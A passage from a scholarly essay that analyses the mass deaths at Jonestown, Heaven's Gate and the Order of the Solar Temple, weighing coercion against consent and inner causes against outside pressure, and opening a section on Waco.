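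Aum could watch its members more closely than Manson could, and it could confine those who faltered in cells. It also gave the killers high rank, so they had more to lose by leaving. The Manson group's role in its murders stayed secret for about three months, while the men who killed the Sakamotos hid theirs for more than five years, partly because the police investigation was weak. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), investigators found the family's remains only after members confessed following the Tokyo subway attack.

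## How Peoples Temple came to the mass deaths at Jonestown

At Jonestown, Peoples Temple's settlement in Guyana, the killing required the help of many people, including nurses, guards and parents, and nearly all of them died in it too. Charles Manson and Shoko Asahara each relied on only a handful of followers to kill. Jim Jones began preaching in Indiana in the early 1950s, and his church ran nursing homes. He and his followers seem to have started talking about dying together only in 1973, five years before the poisonings of 18 November 1978.

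### An activist church

Jones left his first post, as a student pastor in Indianapolis, because the congregation would not let him bring in Black worshippers. He founded his own church in 1954. Wessinger describes how Jones, as director of the city's human rights commission in 1961, integrated restaurants, the telephone company and a hospital. He and his wife, Marceline, adopted children of several races. But he also deceived people from early on. He was a communist who had decided to work from inside a church, and he staged some of his faith healings with accomplices.

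Fear of nuclear war drove Jones's early moves. He read a magazine's list of the safest places to hide and took his family to one of them, in Brazil. In 1965 he led his followers to another, Redwood Valley in northern California. He had predicted that the bombs would fall on 15 July 1967. When they did not, he said he knew the real date but would not reveal it. His followers got used to the idea that disaster was close and that they could survive it by moving somewhere safer.

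The Temple grew quickly in California, especially after it opened churches in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple Timeline* puts its peak membership at about 5,000. Most members were Black, while young, college-educated whites did much of the administration. The Temple ran care homes, helped poor people claim benefits and campaigned for left-wing politicians. In 1976, Jones became chair of San Francisco's housing authority.

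Hundreds of members lived communally and handed over their wages or Social Security cheques in return for room and board, so they had the most to lose by leaving. Others could leave just by no longer attending, as most former members did, according to The Jonestown Institute, which runs San Diego State University's archive on the Temple.

### Discipline and the first tests

The Temple already punished dissent. CDAMM's *Jim Jones, Jonestown, and the Peoples Temple of the Disciples of Christ*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, describes how self-criticism meetings about matters such as rudeness to an elder turned into "catharsis" sessions with public confessions and beatings. In one case, described in The Irish Times' *Death at Jonestown*, a 16-year-old girl was hit 75 times in front of 600 people for kissing another woman. Her parents, Elmer and Deanna Mertle, later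 left the Temple, changed their names to Al and Jeannie Mills, and became two of its most determined opponents.

Members also informed on each other. Edith Roller, a former college professor, wrote to Jones from San Francisco about a woman called Mabel, who was going from person to person during a service, "no doubt pouring out her insubordinate comments". In the letter, which appears in *The Writings of Edith Roller*, Roller asked that people like Mabel be made to take their turn. In another letter she confessed faults of her own. When friends write letters like these, a person with doubts has good reason to keep quiet, and may never learn how many others share those doubts.

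The first talk of collective death followed the defection of eight young members in 1973. That October, after an arson attack on the San Francisco church, the Temple's board decided to build a farming settlement in Guyana, a socialist, English-speaking country with a Black-led government. Collective death and emigration therefore came up in the same year, as responses to the same fear. In 1976 Jones gave wine to some key members, then falsely told them it was poison. He would need these people if he ever gave a real order to die. Those who stayed calm had passed a test and had behaved once as if they accepted his right to kill them.

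### The move to Guyana

Only about 50 people lived at the settlement in early 1977. That spring, according to Drake University's *Concerned Relatives Documents and Responses*, a group of defectors began to organise against Jones, and several talked to a reporter. The tax authorities were also examining the Temple's income. About 600 members moved to Guyana in three months that summer. In August the magazine *New West* published the defectors' accounts of life inside the Temple, which apparently prompted Jones to move to Guyana permanently. By the end of the year Jonestown had about 1,000 residents.

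Many members had gone to Jonestown gladly, hoping to escape racism and build something better. They worked up to eleven hours a day, six days a week, and spent their evenings in meetings and classes. As more people arrived, meals became mostly rice and beans. Leaders censored mail, and children often lived apart from their parents. Punishments now included sedation and confinement in small spaces.

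The move did more than any other step to make leaving difficult. In San Francisco, a discontented member could take a bus home. Jonestown was six miles from an airstrip and 150 from the capital, Georgetown, and residents did not keep their own passports or tickets. The Jonestown Institute's list of people who left includes Leon Broussard, who walked to the nearest town in late 1977 and told a policeman that he wanted to go home. The US consul happened to be in the area, and the next day a Temple official handed over Broussard's passport and return ticket. Leaving was possible, but Broussard had needed luck and the consul's help. The choice was much harder for residents who had children in the dormitories or a spouse who wanted to stay.

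### The Stoen case and the first siege

John Victor Stoen was born in January 1972 to Grace Stoen, a Temple member. Her husband Tim, the Temple's lawyer, signed a statement that Jones was the father. Grace left in July 1976 and Tim left later, but the boy stayed in Jonestown, and the two fought together for custody. Jones vowed to keep the child even if it meant dying. He told followers he would stand by any of them in the same way, so giving up one boy would have damaged his claim to protect everyone.

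In September 1977 a lawyer for the Temple's opponents in a lawsuit brought court papers to Jonestown. For six days residents, including children, used a few guns and farm tools to stand guard against an attack. Edith Roller, who arrived four months later, heard from a roommate that opponents had come onto the land and fired shots. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says Jones staged the siege, so there were apparently no attackers.

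Jones also called for a vote on suicide during the crisis. *Rhetoric, Revolution, and Resistance in Jonestown, Guyana* (Moore, 2013) reports that Tim Carter, a survivor, recalled two people voting in favour and three more joining them the next day. All five were women in the leadership. If Carter remembered correctly, nearly everyone at Jonestown rejected the idea when they first had the chance. Yet Jones told Guyana's deputy prime minister over the radio that all but two residents had voted to die rather than go back to the United States.

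### The Concerned Relatives

Tim Stoen, the Millses and other former members joined with relatives of people in Guyana to campaign as the Concerned Relatives. They sued for custody and property, held press conferences and lobbied Congress. They called Jonestown a concentration camp and said Jones had brainwashed its residents.

In March 1978 a Temple member, Pam Moton, wrote to members of Congress that it was "better even to die than to be constantly harassed". In April the Concerned Relatives opened a list of accusations with her letter. The Temple defended the statement in a press release that quoted Martin Luther King on the courage to die for a cause. In May Deborah Layton Blakey, one of the Temple's financial secretaries, defected and swore a statement about the threat of mass suicide. Her account alarmed more relatives, and the State Department had embassy staff check on residents.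 People at Jonestown took each inquiry as further proof of a conspiracy.

The campaign did little to change the rules at Jonestown, though it may have made them stricter. Leaders briefed residents at length on what to say before official visitors arrived, so anyone who complained to a consul had to depart from the script in front of people who would still be there after the consul left. Jones was also getting worse, and drugs sometimes left him unable to function.

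### What "revolutionary suicide" meant

Jones took the phrase "revolutionary suicide" from Huey Newton, a founder of the Black Panther Party, who used it as the title of his 1973 memoir. Newton meant that a revolutionary fights poverty and oppression knowing that the police or the state will probably kill him. The revolutionary does not want to die, but he accepts the risk because he might change something. Newton contrasted this with "reactionary suicide", the self-destruction of people crushed by those conditions.

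Jones kept the term "revolutionary suicide" but dropped the idea of fighting, and used it to mean people killing themselves together to protest against capitalism. He condemned ordinary suicide as selfish and said that anyone who committed it would be reincarnated for 10,000 years. At a meeting in February 1978, he argued against armed resistance, saying that the troops sent against Jonestown might be Black and that the community would lose its moral force if it shot them.

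Moore argues that the language was persuasive because it was already familiar. About 70% of the people who died at Jonestown were Black, and many members had watched the state kill Black activists or fail to protect them. Moore sees the deaths as a kind of martyrdom, a weapon of the weak. She is a scholar of religion whose sisters, Carolyn Layton and Annie Moore, belonged to Jones's inner circle and died at Jonestown.

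Her account explains why the phrase appealed to people, but Jones changed its meaning more than it seems. Newton's revolutionary risks death for a chance of success, while Jones's followers would die whether or not anyone noticed the protest. Some of them saw the difference, and others gave the phrase their own meanings. On a tape from the late summer of 1978, some speakers want to show solidarity with freedom fighters abroad, and some are just tired of running.

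### White Nights

Residents used the name White Nights for several kinds of crisis meeting. The Jonestown Institute's *What are White Nights?* finds two or three if the term means an armed siege lasting days, and about a dozen if it means a meeting where people came to the microphone and pledged to die. All-night meetings about the community's problems happened almost weekly. Counting every meeting at which Jones mentioned death brings the total to nearly 100, but that definition is too broad to be useful.

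Rehearsals with fake poison were much rarer at Jonestown. Layton Blakey described only one in the five months she lived there. It may be the one that Roller's journal for 16 February 1978 records.

The loudspeakers woke everyone at six that morning. Jones said that a friendly minister had lost his post in Guyana's government and that the army was on manoeuvres nearby. All day people queued to suggest where the community might go, and Africa usually won the votes. Roller proposed sending the young people to join a revolution there. Jones then announced that there was no alternative to revolutionary suicide. Medical staff brought in a container of juice that he said would kill painlessly in about 45 minutes. The old people drank first, sitting down. Anyone could voice reservations but then had to drink before the others. When somebody asked about the babies in the nursery, Jones said they had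 "already been taken care of".

Roller, who was 62, thought the order to drink poison was out of proportion to the danger and would have preferred to die fighting. Part of her doubted that the poison was real. She regretted the books she would not write and worried that her sisters would think Jones a lunatic. But she saw how quiet and obedient everyone was, and decided to drink without hesitation and behave in a way she could be proud of. One boy was pleased that he would get off the punishment crew. A few people seemed to collapse. Just before Roller's turn, Jones said the drink was only punch with something a little stronger in it. That evening the group discussed sending the choir to churches in Georgetown.

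Roller's journal is the best evidence of how the rehearsals affected members, because she was loyal and wrote it at the time. The votes didn't bind Jones. Anyone who objected was moved to the front of the queue and would have been among the first to drink if the poison had been real. Since everyone survived, members could reasonably conclude that next time they should go along and wait for Jones to call it off. Roller could doubt him and still obey, and people watching her would not have seen the doubt.

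Jones and the residents also began to discuss killing the children. On 12 April residents said publicly that they would kill their children before letting fascists find them. Jones said that a child over eleven could fight with a cutlass, but that in an overwhelming invasion "we would gently put them to sleep".

While Jones talked to the community about protest, his inner circle privately discussed how to carry out the deaths. Carolyn Layton asked him in a memo how they would know when the time had come and whether to give everyone pills. Annie Moore considered exhaust fumes and poisoned food or water. She did not expect people to queue up for death, and thought "a select group would have to kill the majority of the people secretly".

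### Ryan's visit

Leo Ryan, a congressman from California, flew to Guyana in November 1978 to find out whether Jonestown was holding people against their will. He described his mission as neutral, but he brought several Concerned Relatives and reporters who had written critically about the Temple. After long negotiations, Jones let most of them in on 17 November. That evening the community's band played, and the crowd cheered when Ryan told them that Jonestown seemed to be the best thing that had ever happened to many of them. Later that night, a resident slipped the visitors a note asking for help to get out.

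Eleven people walked away through the jungle early the next morning. Sixteen others asked to leave with Ryan, including members of two families who had been with Jones for many years. For a few hours, anyone could leave by saying so in front of a congressman and television cameras, though that still meant defying Jones in public. As Ryan was leaving, a resident named Don Sly attacked him with a knife but did not injure him. Gunmen followed Ryan's group to the airstrip and killed him and four others.

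In *The Last To Die*, Moore (1985) concludes that Jones planned the shooting carefully, though he told his followers he had not. She writes that he sent Larry Layton, who was posing as a defector, to bring down Ryan's plane in the air, and sent the gunmen when he learned there would be two planes. Her account is more believable than Jones's denial, because he knew beforehand what Layton meant to do and the gunmen came straight back to report. The killings ended any chance of negotiating or emigrating, and Jones then gave them as the reason everyone had to die.

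### The last meeting

A tape recorder captured part of the final meeting. Howard, Whicker and colleagues transcribed and annotated the recording in *Q042 Transcript of November 18 Project*. Jones opened by saying that someone on the plane would shoot the pilot and that soldiers would then parachute in and butcher the children. He asked whether anyone disagreed.

Christine Miller argued against Jones's call for everyone to die. She asked whether it was too late to go to Russia, since residents had been learning Russian. Jones said it was, because the killing had started. She suggested an airlift. She said too few people had left for everyone else to give up their lives over it, the babies deserved to live, and a group that destroyed itself let its enemies win. When she said "as long as there's life, there's hope", Jones answered that hope runs out some day because everybody dies.

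Jones was polite to Miller, called her a good agitator and promised to have someone telephone the Russians. Howard and colleagues find no evidence that anyone tried. The crowd, more than Jones, silenced her. One woman asked Miller why she didn't just leave, and later shouted that Miller must be scared to die. Jim McElvane, who had run security in San Francisco and had arrived two days before, told Miller that she was alive only because of Jones. When Miller claimed a right to decide her own fate, people shouted. She then asked Jones whether he wanted to see John Victor die, which caused an uproar. She complained that people became hostile to anyone with a different idea, and soon afterwards she said that was all she had to say.

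Miller's dissent shows that a resident could oppose Jones at length, but it also showed everyone else what would happen if they joined in. Nobody on the tape supports her. One woman says she had felt as Miller did but changed her mind that day because most of the people who left were white. Jones had made the same claim minutes earlier. It was wrong, since about as many Black people as white people left that day, but he may not have known about everyone who left.

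The children died first. Two young mothers, who each had a relative among the people who had slipped away that morning, poisoned their babies and then themselves. On the tape, Maria Katsaris, one of Jones's closest aides, says the children are crying only because the drink is bitter. Jones tells adults to stop upsetting their children by telling them they are dying. Much later he calls for a vat so the adults can begin. Moore points out that after the children were dead, their parents were almost certain to follow.

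### Suicide, murder and what nobody knows

The children who died, between 279 and 294 depending on the count, cannot have committed suicide. Moore accepts this, but argues that parents who killed their children to spare them torture did not murder them. She compares these parents with Jewish mothers in Nazi-occupied Poland who drowned their children, and with Japanese civilians on Saipan who jumped from cliffs with theirs. The comparison with Poland is poor because the Nazis really were coming to kill. Saipan is closer because the people there believed false stories about what American troops would do. Parents' sincere belief may reduce their guilt, but it does not excuse the people who invented the story about paratroopers.

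Josef Dieckman, in The Jonestown Institute's *Murder vs. Suicide*, adds 162 people aged 65 or over to 279 children and counts 48% of the dead as murdered on grounds of age alone. He is right that frail people who depended on others for food and care could hardly refuse. But age alone doesn't show whether an older person chose to die. Roller's journal shows a woman not much younger making up her mind, and she wrote that many of the old people had been grateful to die in February. Dieckman also estimates that only about 75 people were true suicides, but this is a guess because it rests on assumptions such as that half of the remaining adults believed the threats of torture.

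Armed guards surrounded the meeting. Hall considers their presence at least implicitly coercive, but notes that the guards spoke of their own coming deaths in glorious terms and then drank the poison too. Wessinger finds no evidence that anyone drank at gunpoint. But guards can keep people from running without aiming a gun, and few people tried to run. Two men escaped during the poisoning, and two elderly people survived by staying out of sight.

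The physical evidence is poor. Leslie Mootoo, the Guyanese pathologist, saw injection marks on about 70 bodies. Moore thinks they were adults, while Dieckman says nobody knows their ages. Some of the people injected may have chosen it and others may have resisted. Mootoo's figures varied over the years, and his samples disappeared after he gave them to the US embassy. Routine embalming in the United States destroyed most of the remaining evidence, and pathologists did only seven autopsies.

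Witness accounts don't settle whether people died willingly, either. Odell Rhodes, one of the two men who escaped during the poisoning, always said that most did. The other, Stanley Clayton, at first remembered one person resisting but later described several. The recording is even less reliable as a measure of consent. Jones could pause it with a button, and *Death Tape Q042 Transcript* counts at least 80 pauses in 44 minutes, some of them just as people are shouting or screaming. A note from the last day, reproduced in *The Last Day of Peoples Temple*, says "We have all chosen to die for this cause", but its writer could speak only for themselves.

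Pledges made beforehand are weak evidence too. In 1978 a teenager named Thom Bogue wrote that he would blow himself up with nitroglycerin for the cause. He had tried to escape several times, and on 18 November he left with Ryan.

Members who were elsewhere provide a better test. About 80 people from the Temple's house in Georgetown survived. An order to die reached the house by radio, and Sharon Amos killed her three children and herself, but the others did not follow. The Georgetown group may have been less devoted, and some may not have heard the order in time. Still, they had lived with the same doctrine and much of the same talk of death. But they did not have Jones in front of them, a crowd shouting down objections, guards, or children already dying. This suggests that many people at Jonestown would also have lived if they had been able to decide alone.

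### Hall's argument and its limits

Hall (1987), in *Gone From the Promised Land*, argues that the Temple and its opponents provoked each other to escalate their conflict, in the kind of cycle that the "standard model" describes. He rejects the popular explanation that Jones was a madman who plotted his followers' deaths. He points out that most early books took their view of the Temple from the Concerned Relatives, who had been in a bitter conflict with it and badly needed to avoid blame after the deaths.

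Hall's argument explains the timing of events better than Jones's character does. Members moved to Jonestown in a rush in 1977 because of defectors, reporters and tax officials. The first siege followed a lawyer's visit, and the exchange of threats in the spring of 1978 closely fits Hall's argument. The Concerned Relatives persuaded Ryan to go to Guyana.

Hall's warning about sources is also fair, but the opponents were right about a good deal. Layton Blakey's sworn statement described residents lining up to drink a small cup of what they were told was poison that would kill them in 45 minutes. Roller recorded the same details in her journal, and because she still revered Jones, she had no reason to slant it against him.

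Jones's control explains the steps that led from opponents' pressure to the deaths. The beatings and the wine test came before the Concerned Relatives existed. Jones misreported the vote of September 1977 and overruled the people who wanted to go to Africa, though no opponent forced him to do either. When the custody suit threatened him with the loss of one child, he responded by putting some 300 children at risk. Ryan's visit made a crisis likely but gave nobody a reason to mix cyanide, so Jonathan Smith, a scholar Hall mentions, seems wrong to place the most immediate responsibility for the deaths on Ryan.

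The community might also have survived the visit. More than 900 people had stayed, and Ryan had praised the place the previous evening. Miller made this point to Jones, saying that twenty-odd people were few compared with everyone still there.

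## Mass suicide without a siege: Heaven's Gate and the Order of the Solar Temple

Jim Jones could point to Congressman Ryan's visit as an emergency. Heaven's Gate and the Order of the Solar Temple, two small groups whose members expected to leave the earth for another world, faced no similar event before their members died. No police surrounded either group, and no official had come to inspect it. These cases therefore test whether causes inside a group can be enough to bring about such deaths. The last five Solar Temple deaths occurred on 22 March 1997, about when the Heaven's Gate deaths began, but the two groups had no known connection.

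### Heaven's Gate and its rules

Marshall Applewhite, a music professor who had lost his job, met Bonnie Nettles, a nurse interested in the occult, in Houston in 1972. They came to believe that they were the two witnesses in the Book of Revelation, who die and then rise to heaven in a cloud. They took the cloud to be a spacecraft and began recruiting a crew for it. *Heaven's Gate Timeline*, an entry by the World Religions and Spirituality Project, counts 130 public meetings in the United States and Canada. About 200 people came to one in Waldport, Oregon, in September 1975, and 33 of them joined.

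The sociologists Robert Balch and David Taylor observed the group at this stage. According to Times Higher Education, Balch came across a meeting in Arizona in 1975, and he and Taylor, then a student, posed as recruits and joined for two months.

Later that year Applewhite and Nettles imposed strict rules. They banned sex, friendships, newspapers and television, and gave each member a new name and a partner to travel with. Roughly half the members left. For those who stayed, the rules multiplied until there was, in Balch's words, "a procedure for every conscious moment in life". Applewhite updated a book of procedures daily. Members reported to a "check partner" any way they had behaved differently from their leaders, and they sometimes went for days without speaking to each other. They called the body a "vehicle" and the mind its "operator". Some men, including Applewhite, eventually had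 themselves castrated to end their sexual desire.

Heaven's Gate had about 200 members at its peak and 39 at the end, whose average age was 47. For two decades, members who doubted the teaching or disliked the rules had been free to leave, and most did. This makes the group look much less coercive than Jonestown. The departures may also have made the deaths more likely, because by 1997 few remaining members would have argued against suicide.

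### From a living ascent to leaving the body

Balch and Taylor (2002), in *Making Sense of the Heaven's Gate Suicides*, call the deaths especially surprising because the founders at first taught that followers had to enter heaven in a living body. After Nettles died in 1985, Applewhite said she had left her body behind to reach the "Next Level", a physical heaven in space, and was waiting there for the others. He kept an empty white chair beside him for her when he lectured.

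The new teaching allowed for suicide without requiring it. Members still thought a spacecraft might collect them alive, or that they might reach the Next Level after dying naturally or being killed by the authorities. But Applewhite also taught that real suicide meant turning against the Next Level when it was offered. Members who accepted this definition could no longer object that a plan to kill themselves was suicide, because staying behind now counted as suicide instead.

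Several events in the 1990s brought the group closer to carrying out its plan. In May 1993 it placed a "final offer" in *USA Today*, warning that the earth was about to be "spaded under", and only about twenty people responded. Internet users ridiculed its online appeals. Applewhite wrongly believed that he had cancer. When the comet Hale-Bopp appeared, there were rumours of an object travelling behind it, and Applewhite decided that this was the spacecraft. The comet set the date for a departure the group had been willing to make long before.

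Disappointment probably explains less about Heaven's Gate than about other groups. *New Religious Movements* points out that Heaven's Gate never expected salvation on earth, so its members had no earthly project that could collapse. They had been training to leave the earth since 1975.

### Consent in Heaven's Gate

The 39 people, including Applewhite, died in three groups over about three days in a rented mansion in Rancho Santa Fe, near San Diego. They were aged 26 to 72. Those still alive tidied up after each group. The authorities found no sign of a struggle.

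Nearly all the Heaven's Gate members who died recorded farewell messages beforehand. Balch and Taylor write that they seemed excited about what they were going to do. The tapes are good evidence of the members' mood but weaker evidence that they chose freely. Members made them for the public, in front of people who had checked their behaviour for years, and anyone who was frightened might have hidden their fear.

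The order of the deaths is better evidence. Members of the last group had seen what happened to the others and had a day or two to leave. Applewhite was the third from last to die, so the final two members killed themselves after he was dead. The house had no armed guards, and there were no children whose deaths could push parents to follow. One member, Rio DiAngelo, left during the final week, saying he had work to do outside for the Next Level, and nobody stopped him. The others mailed him copies of the tapes, and he went back and found the bodies.

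Many commentators blame brainwashing for the deaths. *Heaven's Gate Timeline* objects that very few of the people who heard the message joined, and that most of those who joined later left. *Only the ways of space* (2016), a review of Benjamin Zeller's book on the group, reports that Zeller also rejects the idea and explains the deaths by the members' own religion, a mixture of Christian prophecy, New Age seeking and older occult teaching. The turnover shows that the group's methods failed on most people, but they may still have worked on the 39 who stayed.

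The sociologist Janja Lalich takes a position between these two. Her study, *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, draws on interviews with former members, sympathisers and families, and on the group's own recordings. By "bounded choice" she means a sincere decision made inside a closed system of belief, where every other option has come to seem unthinkable. She has also called the deaths murder, which goes too far if murder means killing someone against their will. But even if nobody forced the members, their consent rested on a falsehood. They agreed to board a spacecraft that did not exist because Applewhite, whom they believed to be its captain, told them it was real, and he apparently believed it too.

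Two adherents who had not been in the house, Wayne Cooke and Chuck Humphrey, tried to follow the others in May 1997. Cooke died, and Humphrey survived but killed himself in February 1998. Another former member killed himself in May 1997, but not in the group's manner, and most counts leave him out. Nobody was left to give Cooke and Humphrey orders, so their deaths are the clearest sign that belief, perhaps combined with grief at being left behind, could be enough to lead a member to suicide, though DiAngelo went on spreading the message and did not kill himself.

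### The Order of the Solar Temple

The Solar Temple was much more secretive, and its leaders lied to most of its members. Joseph Di Mambro, a French jeweller who had been in legal trouble over swindling and bad cheques, started a commune near Geneva in the 1970s. He claimed to take orders from hidden "Masters" in Zurich. Luc Jouret, a Belgian homeopath and gifted speaker, joined in 1982 and became the movement's public face, while Di Mambro ran it from behind the scenes. They presented it as a revival of the Knights Templar, a medieval order of Catholic warrior monks.

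Bitter Winter, an online magazine on religion, compares the organisation to a set of Chinese boxes. People who enjoyed Jouret's lectures could join a club, and the keenest club members were invited to join the secret order inside it. The order had 442 members in January 1989, mostly in France, Switzerland and Quebec, and about a hundred by 1993.

Much of what is known about the Solar Temple's last years comes from *Our terrestrial journey is coming to an end* (Mayer, 1999). Jean-François Mayer had studied the group in 1987, and he helped the Swiss police go through its papers after the deaths. The leaders had intended the fires to destroy everything, but some of the incendiary devices failed, and investigators recovered computer files and tapes. The private recordings are especially useful because the leaders wrote their public farewell letters to create a legend.

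According to Mayer, members gave large sums, in some cases millions of dollars, partly to pay for farms where they could survive a coming catastrophe. The leaders spent some of the money on travel and on supporting members who had no income. Fifteen members left after Di Mambro's son Elie exposed the order's apparitions as stage effects. More resigned in 1993 after seeing that their donations had paid for improvements to the leader's house.

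In December 1993, a Swiss officer of the order wrote to Di Mambro that people were saying the apparitions were tricks and the Masters in Zurich did not exist. He admitted that the evidence was growing but promised to keep working for the order. In October 1994, someone murdered him as he was about to leave the farm where he lived.

### What members understood by "transit"

During the 1980s the Solar Temple taught survival. Its leaders moved some of their activities to Canada because they thought it would be safer there, and in 1986 they published a manual on storing food, first aid and living through a nuclear war. In 1990 or 1991 Di Mambro began to speak of a "transit" to another world. *New Religious Movements* attributes the change to the failure of the group's hopes for a new age on earth, which made a heavenly salvation more attractive.

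Di Mambro kept the idea of the transit vague. He compared it to passing through a mirror and suggested that a flying saucer might come. Members had to be ready at any hour. Some thought he meant a move to another country. When one woman asked what it involved, another member told her not to worry, because they would all leave together and she would not notice. She later told the police that she had never imagined collective suicide.

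The inner circle knew more. By February 1993 someone had written a text explaining the departure. On a tape from the spring of 1994, Di Mambro and Jouret complain that the deaths at Waco came before theirs, and Di Mambro promises something "even more spectacular". The leaders still carried on as if the order had a future. On 24 September 1994, six days before the killing began, a hundred people met in Avignon to launch a successor organisation, and many went home thinking they had made a new start.

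### Who chose to die in October 1994

The first victims were Antonio and Nicky Dutoit and their three-month-old son. On 30 September members stabbed them to death at Di Mambro's villa in Morin Heights, Quebec, and then flew to Switzerland. Antonio had operated the stage effects, and the couple had left the order and revealed its secrets. CDAMM's *Order of the Solar Temple* adds that they had defied Di Mambro's orders by having a child, whom they called Emmanuel. Di Mambro had a daughter called Emmanuelle, who he said would bring in the new age, and he seems to have treated the baby as a rival to her. Two other members died in a fire at the villa on 4 October, probably by suicide.

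At a farm in Cheiry, Switzerland, 23 people died. Most had apparently come for a meeting on Sunday 2 October. Nearly all of them had taken or been given a strong sedative before they were shot, and investigators counted 65 bullets. The police think most of them expected a transit, perhaps in a spaceship, but not suicide. Another 25 people, mainly the core group, died at three chalets in Salvan. More of them than at Cheiry probably chose to die, including Di Mambro and Jouret. But the dead at Salvan also included Elie, who was probably killed as a traitor, and Emmanuelle, who was twelve.

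The Swiss magistrate André Piller divided the dead into fifteen true suicides, thirty people whom others had "helped" and seven executed traitors. These figures add up to 52, one fewer than the 53 bodies. His categories closely match those in the order's own farewell letters, which distinguished advanced members, weaker members who needed assistance, and traitors. The thirty are hard to classify because some may have agreed to let somebody else kill them, while others thought they were going to a ceremony. Members who expected a ceremony or a spaceship had not agreed to be shot, so they were murder victims whatever they had said about wanting to leave the earth. Mayer doubts that anyone will ever know how many such victims there were.

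### A small investigation and a large conspiracy

The letters blamed the departure partly on persecution, but Mayer finds that the Solar Temple met "very modest opposition" compared with other controversial groups. An anti-cult association in Martinique enquired about the order in 1991, and a former member criticised it in the media there late the next year. Police in Quebec tapped members' phones for several weeks in early 1993 and caught Jouret and two others in the illegal gun purchase. The three received light sentences, and the surveillance ended.

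The leaders' next troubles concerned money and a passport rather than religion. In October 1993 Di Mambro received three payments of $100,000 in Australia, which led to a French inquiry into his finances. French officials also hesitated to renew his wife Jocelyne's passport because the couple could not prove where they lived. On 25 August 1994 her lawyer wrote that the delay was connected with a criminal investigation and that he would no longer represent her. Five days later someone at Salvan wrote a letter accusing the French interior minister, Charles Pasqua, of trying to destroy the order.

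A note on Jocelyne's computer claimed that all their cars had listening devices and that theirs was the most important police file in the world. Investigators later found no evidence that anyone was watching the group at the time. The fear had some basis, since the police had listened to members' calls in 1993 and a financial inquiry was open, but the leaders turned these facts into a worldwide conspiracy. They thought it would help them, as the note adds that "the concentration of hate against us will give us enough energy to leave". The leaders could also take being hunted as proof that they mattered, at a time when members were leaving because they had decided that the order was a fraud.

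Scholars disagree about how much weight to give outside pressure. Hall thinks his model, in which opponents, reporters and officials combine against a group, fits Jonestown and Waco well, but that mystical beliefs altered the pattern in the Solar Temple. With Philip Schuyler, he argues that the deciding factor is whether leaders can persuade followers that enemies are behind their troubles. In a passage that CDAMM quotes, Wessinger says that without persecution and internal strains, members could just as easily have gone on working for the new age. Massimo Introvigne emphasises publicity, and thinks a marginal group can come to see headlines as the only confirmation of its importance.

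Mayer gives internal dissent the most weight, and the dates support him. Talk of a transit began in 1990 or 1991, about when Elie exposed his father and at least two years before the wiretaps. Mayer doubts that less publicity would have saved anyone. If he is right, officials could not have reassured Di Mambro however well they handled the order, since he found even a polite complaint from a follower unbearable. Outside pressure, real and imagined, probably helped persuade hesitant members of the core group and may have affected the timing of the deaths.

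### Deaths after the leaders were gone

In December 1995 another sixteen people died in a forest clearing near Grenoble, France. Two of the men shot the others, including three children, and then themselves. Because Di Mambro and Jouret were already dead, many journalists suspected outside killers. Mayer notes that investigators found no trace of any, though there was snow on the ground. French courts twice acquitted Michel Tabachnik, a conductor who had lectured to the group. Introvigne thinks three of the dead, a psychotherapist and two police officers, organised the killings.

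Survivors' interviews with the Swiss police help explain why anyone would follow. The shootings had disturbed them, but some said they would have gone if invited, and a few were disappointed that nobody had asked. They gradually decided that the dead had sacrificed themselves to open the way. The order's teaching made this easy to believe, because Jouret had told a small gathering that when the leaders rose to a higher level, everyone below them would rise too. The farewell letters also invited others to come. Di Mambro's death may have helped his reputation among believers, since they could no longer catch him faking an apparition or spending their money.

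The last five died in a house in Saint-Casimir, Quebec, in March 1997. One of them had told the police after the 1995 deaths that he might one day choose to die the same way. After the first attempt failed, a couple's three teenage children said they wanted to live, and the adults let them go. Nobody seems to have given the younger children in the clearing near Grenoble that choice.

### What the two groups had in common

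Heaven's Gate is better evidence than the Solar Temple that a group can commit mass suicide without outside pressure. Chryssides notes in *Approaching Heaven's Gate* that few people had heard of the group and that it had not featured in anti-cult literature. After Waco, Applewhite feared that the government would kill his followers, and the group owned a few guns, but no agency was pursuing it. Its members seem to have cared much more about where they believed they were going than about being pursued.

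The two groups differed most in how they treated people who wanted to leave. Heaven's Gate let them go and told those who stayed what was planned. The Solar Temple treated leaving as breaking an oath, and its leaders hid the plan from most of the people it would kill. Di Mambro relied on secrecy and murder because he could hardly have got 53 people to agree to his plan. Applewhite did not need to deceive anyone about the method, because everyone unwilling had already left.

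Both leaders also thought they were seriously ill, Di Mambro with good reason. James Lewis argues that Di Mambro's failing health mattered more than prophecy or provocation. His health may well explain why the first deaths came in 1994. But the 21 people who later died in France and Quebec had no ailing leader to follow, and neither did Cooke and Humphrey.

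## When confrontation with the authorities leads to violence

In 1993, police surrounded the Branch Davidians for 51 days, something they never did with Heaven's Gate or the Solar Temple. The Davidians were an offshoot of the Seventh-day Adventists. Their leader, David Koresh, taught that an evil power he called Babylon would attack them shortly before the end of the world, and the attack by armed federal agents fit that prediction. The case is the main evidence for the view that the state can provoke the violence it wants to prevent.

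### How each side confirms the other's fears

In what Lewis calls the "standard model", a group's suspicion and outside pressure reinforce each other. It often starts with alarming reports from former members or relatives, which lead officials to prepare for the worst, perhaps with undercover agents or a raid. The group sees this as the persecution its prophet foretold, and its defences then alarm the officials further. Moderates on both sides lose influence, because members who want to compromise look like traitors and officials who want to wait look weak.

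Dick Anthony, Thomas Robbins and Steven Barrie-Anthony call this mutual hostility "reciprocal totalism". They argue that a group and its fiercest opponents can come to think alike. Believers see their opponents as agents of Satan, campaigners see believers as brainwashed cultists, and each side treats the other's hostility as confirmation. This idea helps explain why the two sides find it so hard to talk, but it overstates how alike they usually are and doesn't adequately cover groups that gave their neighbours good reason to worry.

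Leoni Connah's *Violence and New Religious Movements* (2021) focuses more on what a group believes its enemies are doing than on what they actually do. Connah combines this "perceived pressure" with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with their experience. A leader promises success, fails, and blames outsiders. Violence then becomes a way to make the prophecy come true. Connah asks scholars to pay more attention to perceived pressure, without quite claiming that it matters more than actual pressure, and admits that the two are hard to separate when so many of the members are dead.

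Connah's cases are Peoples Temple and Aum Shinrikyo. Aum fits the argument well, since Wessinger, whom Connah quotes, thought the outside pressure on it was "hardly extreme". The argument is weakened because Connah counts poor recruitment, bad press and a lost election as pressures, and most new religions have had at least one of these. It does more to explain how a violent leader saw the world than why that leader turned to killing when so many others who felt persecuted did not. It is also less useful for Waco, where the Davidians could see tanks outside.

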